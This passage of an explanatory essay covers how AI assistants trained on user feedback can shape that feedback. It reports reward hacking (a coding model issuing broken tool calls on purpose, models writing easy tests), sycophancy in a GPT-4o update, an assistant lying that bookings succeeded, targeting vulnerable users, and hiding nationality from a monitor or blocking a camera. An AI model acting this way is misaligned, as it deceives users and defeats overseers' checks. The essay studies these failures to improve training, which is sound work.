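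Suppose following up 500 people costs $20 each, or $10,000. The new version will go to a million users, and a wrong decision costs $0.50 per user. If the follow-up lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 20% to 15%, it saves an expected $25,000. Such a follow-up is worth more the more the new version differs from those on which the developer has already tested the simulator.

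## When the model influences its own feedback

Corrections for delayed labels mostly assume that the model doesn't affect whether a label arrives, when it arrives or what it is. Once someone has clicked on the ad for running shoes, the shop reports any sale, whether the platform had predicted a 1% or a 10% chance of one. But an assistant's responses can affect whether a user comes back to report the result, how the user judges it, and even which result the user wants.

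In advertising, the assumption is strained at an earlier stage, because predictions set the bids and bids determine which clicks happen. *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) points out that mostly ads with a high predicted value win space and enter the next round of training data. An ad that the model underrates gets few showings, so the model has little chance to correct its mistake. *AIE* (2024) describes how high bids can also win space for less relevant ads, whose records then skew the training data. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes a problem with the reference conversion rate that a platform uses to adjust its bids. If the platform calculates this rate only from auctions it won, the rate is too high and keeps drifting upward.

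Better training can reduce such errors. In a live test at Yahoo Japan, Suzumura (2022), in *An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising*, greatly reduced the selection bias by learning from the data for all ads together. The platform's influence also mostly ends with the click. An assistant has more ways to influence its feedback:

| What the assistant changes | Example with job applications |
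|---|---|
| Which outcomes the developer records | Users whose applications failed stop coming back |
| How users judge the result | Praise makes a weak letter seem strong |
| What users want or do | Users settle for jobs that are easier to get |

None of this requires the model to have a plan, because training reinforces whatever earns a high recorded reward.

### Failures that drop out of the data

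Composer, the Cursor model trained on programmers' responses, learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved the tool calls it makes to read files or run commands. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples were never penalized. Composer learned to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

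A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one way of responding succeeds 20% of the time, but 90% of its failures drop out of the data. Another succeeds half the time, and the developer records everything:

| | Real successes and failures per 100 attempts | Recorded successes and failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response that hides failures | 20 and 80 | 20 and 8 | 71% |
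| Better response | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50% |

With p as the true success rate and d as the share of failures that go missing, the apparent rate is:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Training on these records would favour the worse response. In principle, importance weights could correct the bias. If the developer knows that only a tenth of the failures remain in the records, each one can count ten times, which restores the original 80. But the share that goes missing depends on the model's behaviour, which training changes. If 95% of the next version's 80 failures go missing, only four remain. With the old weight of ten, they count as 40, and the success rate appears to be 33%.

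The safer fix is to count every attempt. If 20 of 100 attempts succeed, the success rate is 20% whether or not the failures left a record.

The same thing can happen when people leave. If curt replies after a rejection drive disappointed applicants away, the developer hears about fewer failures and may train the assistant to be curt. This is informative censoring, but the model now causes it, so a correction fitted to last month's users may not work for the next version. The assistant can also affect when feedback arrives. Telling someone to give a new diet another month may be good advice, but it also delays complaints until after the window ends.

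Counting every attempt isn't enough if some successes go unreported. In the earlier example, 20% of applicants got an interview and 30% of those reported it, so a developer who counted silence as failure measured a success rate of 6%. If the assistant ended its replies by asking users to report any interviews, reporting might rise to 60% and the measured rate to 12%, even though no more applicants got interviews. Contacting a random sample of users on a fixed date removes most of the incentive to prompt users for reports, unless the assistant's behaviour also affects who answers.

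Composer also avoided bad rewards by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate.

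A model can raise the share of its edits that users keep by attempting only the safest requests, so the developer has to measure kept edits as a share of all requests. Suppose users make 100 requests and would keep 70 of the edits if the model attempted every request. If it attempts only the 50 safest, users might keep 45. The share of edits kept rises from 70% to 90%, but the number of completed requests falls from 70 to 45.

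Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a fair point about broken tool calls, which leave users with unfinished work, but it is less convincing for faults that users enjoy or can't see, because nobody complains about those.

### Praise that raises the rating

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day, which took about a day.

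OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

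Before the release, the model had done well in a small live test and in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. Live tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly repeat the signal used in training. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The company now says it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when live test results are good.

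Later experiments have measured how flattery affects people's judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

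The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also 13% more willing to use the AI again. Across the experiments, people rated affirming responses 9–15% higher in quality.

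A reward model trained on such ratings would therefore learn to score the response that made people less willing to make up higher than the other. Telling participants that an AI had written the response didn't protect them from this effect. The study measured people's intentions but didn't check whether they later apologized. It also had no neutral response for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval instead of the flattery.

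Ratings of real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* studied conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting someone's messages to a partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had already acted against their own values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. Users can correct a rating in hindsight only if they have discovered the mistake, and even then they may never come back to report it, so the researchers treat their counts of actual harm as a lower bound.

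### The booking that never happened

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test how far training on user feedback can change a model's behavior. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The user tends to give a bad rating if the assistant admits the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

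The researchers tried to stop this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A developer who waited until the travel date would find the false confirmations, but would not notice a problem when a user had decided to stay home.

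In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use or violent urges. Only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging these, and the background descriptions of those users hinted that they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage them and behaved normally with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different after training.

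Averages in a live test could miss such harm too. Suppose bad outcomes rise from 10% to 60% among the vulnerable 2% and stay at 10% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 11%, and detecting that increase would take about 15,000 users per group. If the developer could identify the vulnerable users and compare only them, fewer than 20 per group would be enough.

Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

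The simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour because the researchers had instructed them to. The experiments are therefore strong evidence of how training on such feedback affects a model, but they don't show how often real people give it. The researchers found similar behaviour in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading models.

### Getting people to want something else

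The booking assistant that talks people out of travelling changes what they do. Over a longer period, an assistant might change what they want. Suppose 20% of applicants for engineering jobs get an interview, compared with 50% of applicants for sales jobs. If an assistant persuades half of the would-be engineers to apply for sales jobs instead, the interview rate for this group rises from 20% to 35%. Every interview is real, every label is final, and the new sales applicants may be sincerely pleased. Some of them got good advice and others gave up a career they could have had, but we can't tell which from the interview rate.

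*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem mathematically. Standard training assumes a person's preferences stay fixed. In the paper's model, the value of an action depends on the person's current state of mind, which the AI can change.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 but also turns him into a believer, and each theory after that scores +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that maximizes the total score, with each step scored by Bob's preferences at the time, will convert him.

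The obvious remedy is to choose more carefully whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this and find flaws in all of them. Four are especially relevant to an assistant:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It can pay to change users early and collect their approval later |
| The user's at the end | Any change is acceptable if the user ends up approving of it |
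| The user's at the start | The assistant may hold people to goals they would have outgrown |
| Every possible version of the user, all of whom must find the help at least as good as none | Often the only acceptable choice is to do nothing |

Hindsight ratings are better than immediate ones when the user has only learned more facts, but not when the assistant has also changed the user's standards. If an assistant helps people look for jobs, for example, its developer could record what each applicant wanted at the start and measure success against both that goal and the applicant's later one. This wouldn't settle which goal is better, but it would show whether the assistant keeps moving people towards easier jobs.

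Some evidence suggests that flattery changes what people look for. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Including a neutral AI avoids the problem with the *Science* study, which compared flattery with disapproval.

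People kept rating the flattering AI as more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. Compared with the neutral group, their preference for advice from friends and family over AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70). These differences are small, and the flattery had no detectable effect on time spent with others or on emotional well-being. But a developer who waited three weeks and asked people to rate the assistant again would have seen no sign of either difference.

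In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a style is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

### The dispute over longer horizons

Many people's first idea for reducing flattery by AI assistants is to reward later results. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Hindsight simulation is based on the same reasoning.

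Carroll and colleagues show why optimizing over a longer horizon sometimes works. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust later recommendations less, so a system that counts only the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

But a longer horizon also lets training discover strategies that take many steps, and it gives influence that lowers reward at first more time to raise it later. For example, converting Bob loses 100 points if only the first step counts but gains 100 over three steps. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was unstable at that length, so this is weak evidence about better methods.

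In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) disagree most sharply with Liang and colleagues' hindsight method. They accept that hindsight feedback addresses flattery, which takes only one response, but worry more about strategies that combine several harmless-looking steps. For example, an assistant might help a user set career goals in January and earn a reward in March if the user has met them. Training could teach it to suggest easy goals, and a reviewer might find nothing wrong with the suggestions in January or the congratulations in March.

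For an assistant that answers isolated questions, the evidence favours looking at later outcomes, because flattery is a demonstrated problem, while steering over many steps has been shown mainly in artificial settings. Steering is a greater concern when an assistant remembers its users, advises them for months and is rewarded for how things turn out.

### Approval without waiting for the outcome

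Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and with an overseer's judgement of whether it will be useful later:

ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

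The overseer considers an action's likely later effects, but training doesn't reward the action based on what happens later. In the career example, an adviser would judge the goals in January, and the reward in March would not affect how the assistant learns to suggest goals. The assistant would therefore have no incentive to set up an easy success.

The researchers tested this in three settings designed to tempt a model into cheating. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple grid world:

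| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write easy tests, then poor code that passes them | Write more useful tests and better code |
| Summarize a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decide without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

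The researchers designed the loan task so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then based its decision on that difference. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality caught almost none of this.

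MONA earned less recorded reward than ordinary training in the programming and loan tasks. But its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests, and in the loan task it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the grid world, based on the original team's published results for a neural network. With ordinary training, the model cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the best run still didn't cheat but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used far less training than the original experiment, which may explain most of the gap.

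More training also wouldn't enable MONA to learn an excellent long-term strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because developers could still detect and correct cheating in those systems. Models have become much more capable since, so this advice may not hold for long.

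MONA doesn't stop flattery either, because a flattering reply can win the overseer's approval in a single step. A developer also can't simply use late outcomes to decide what to approve. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a separate, frozen model, the trained model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. A reward model trained on interviews could similarly reward the assistant for steering engineers into sales, because that leads to more interviews.

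A developer could instead ask career advisers to judge each piece of advice. The advisers might approve polished letters that employers ignore, so they would need to see the results of past randomized comparisons to learn which kinds of letter work. They could still reject advice that gets interviews by lowering the applicant's ambitions.
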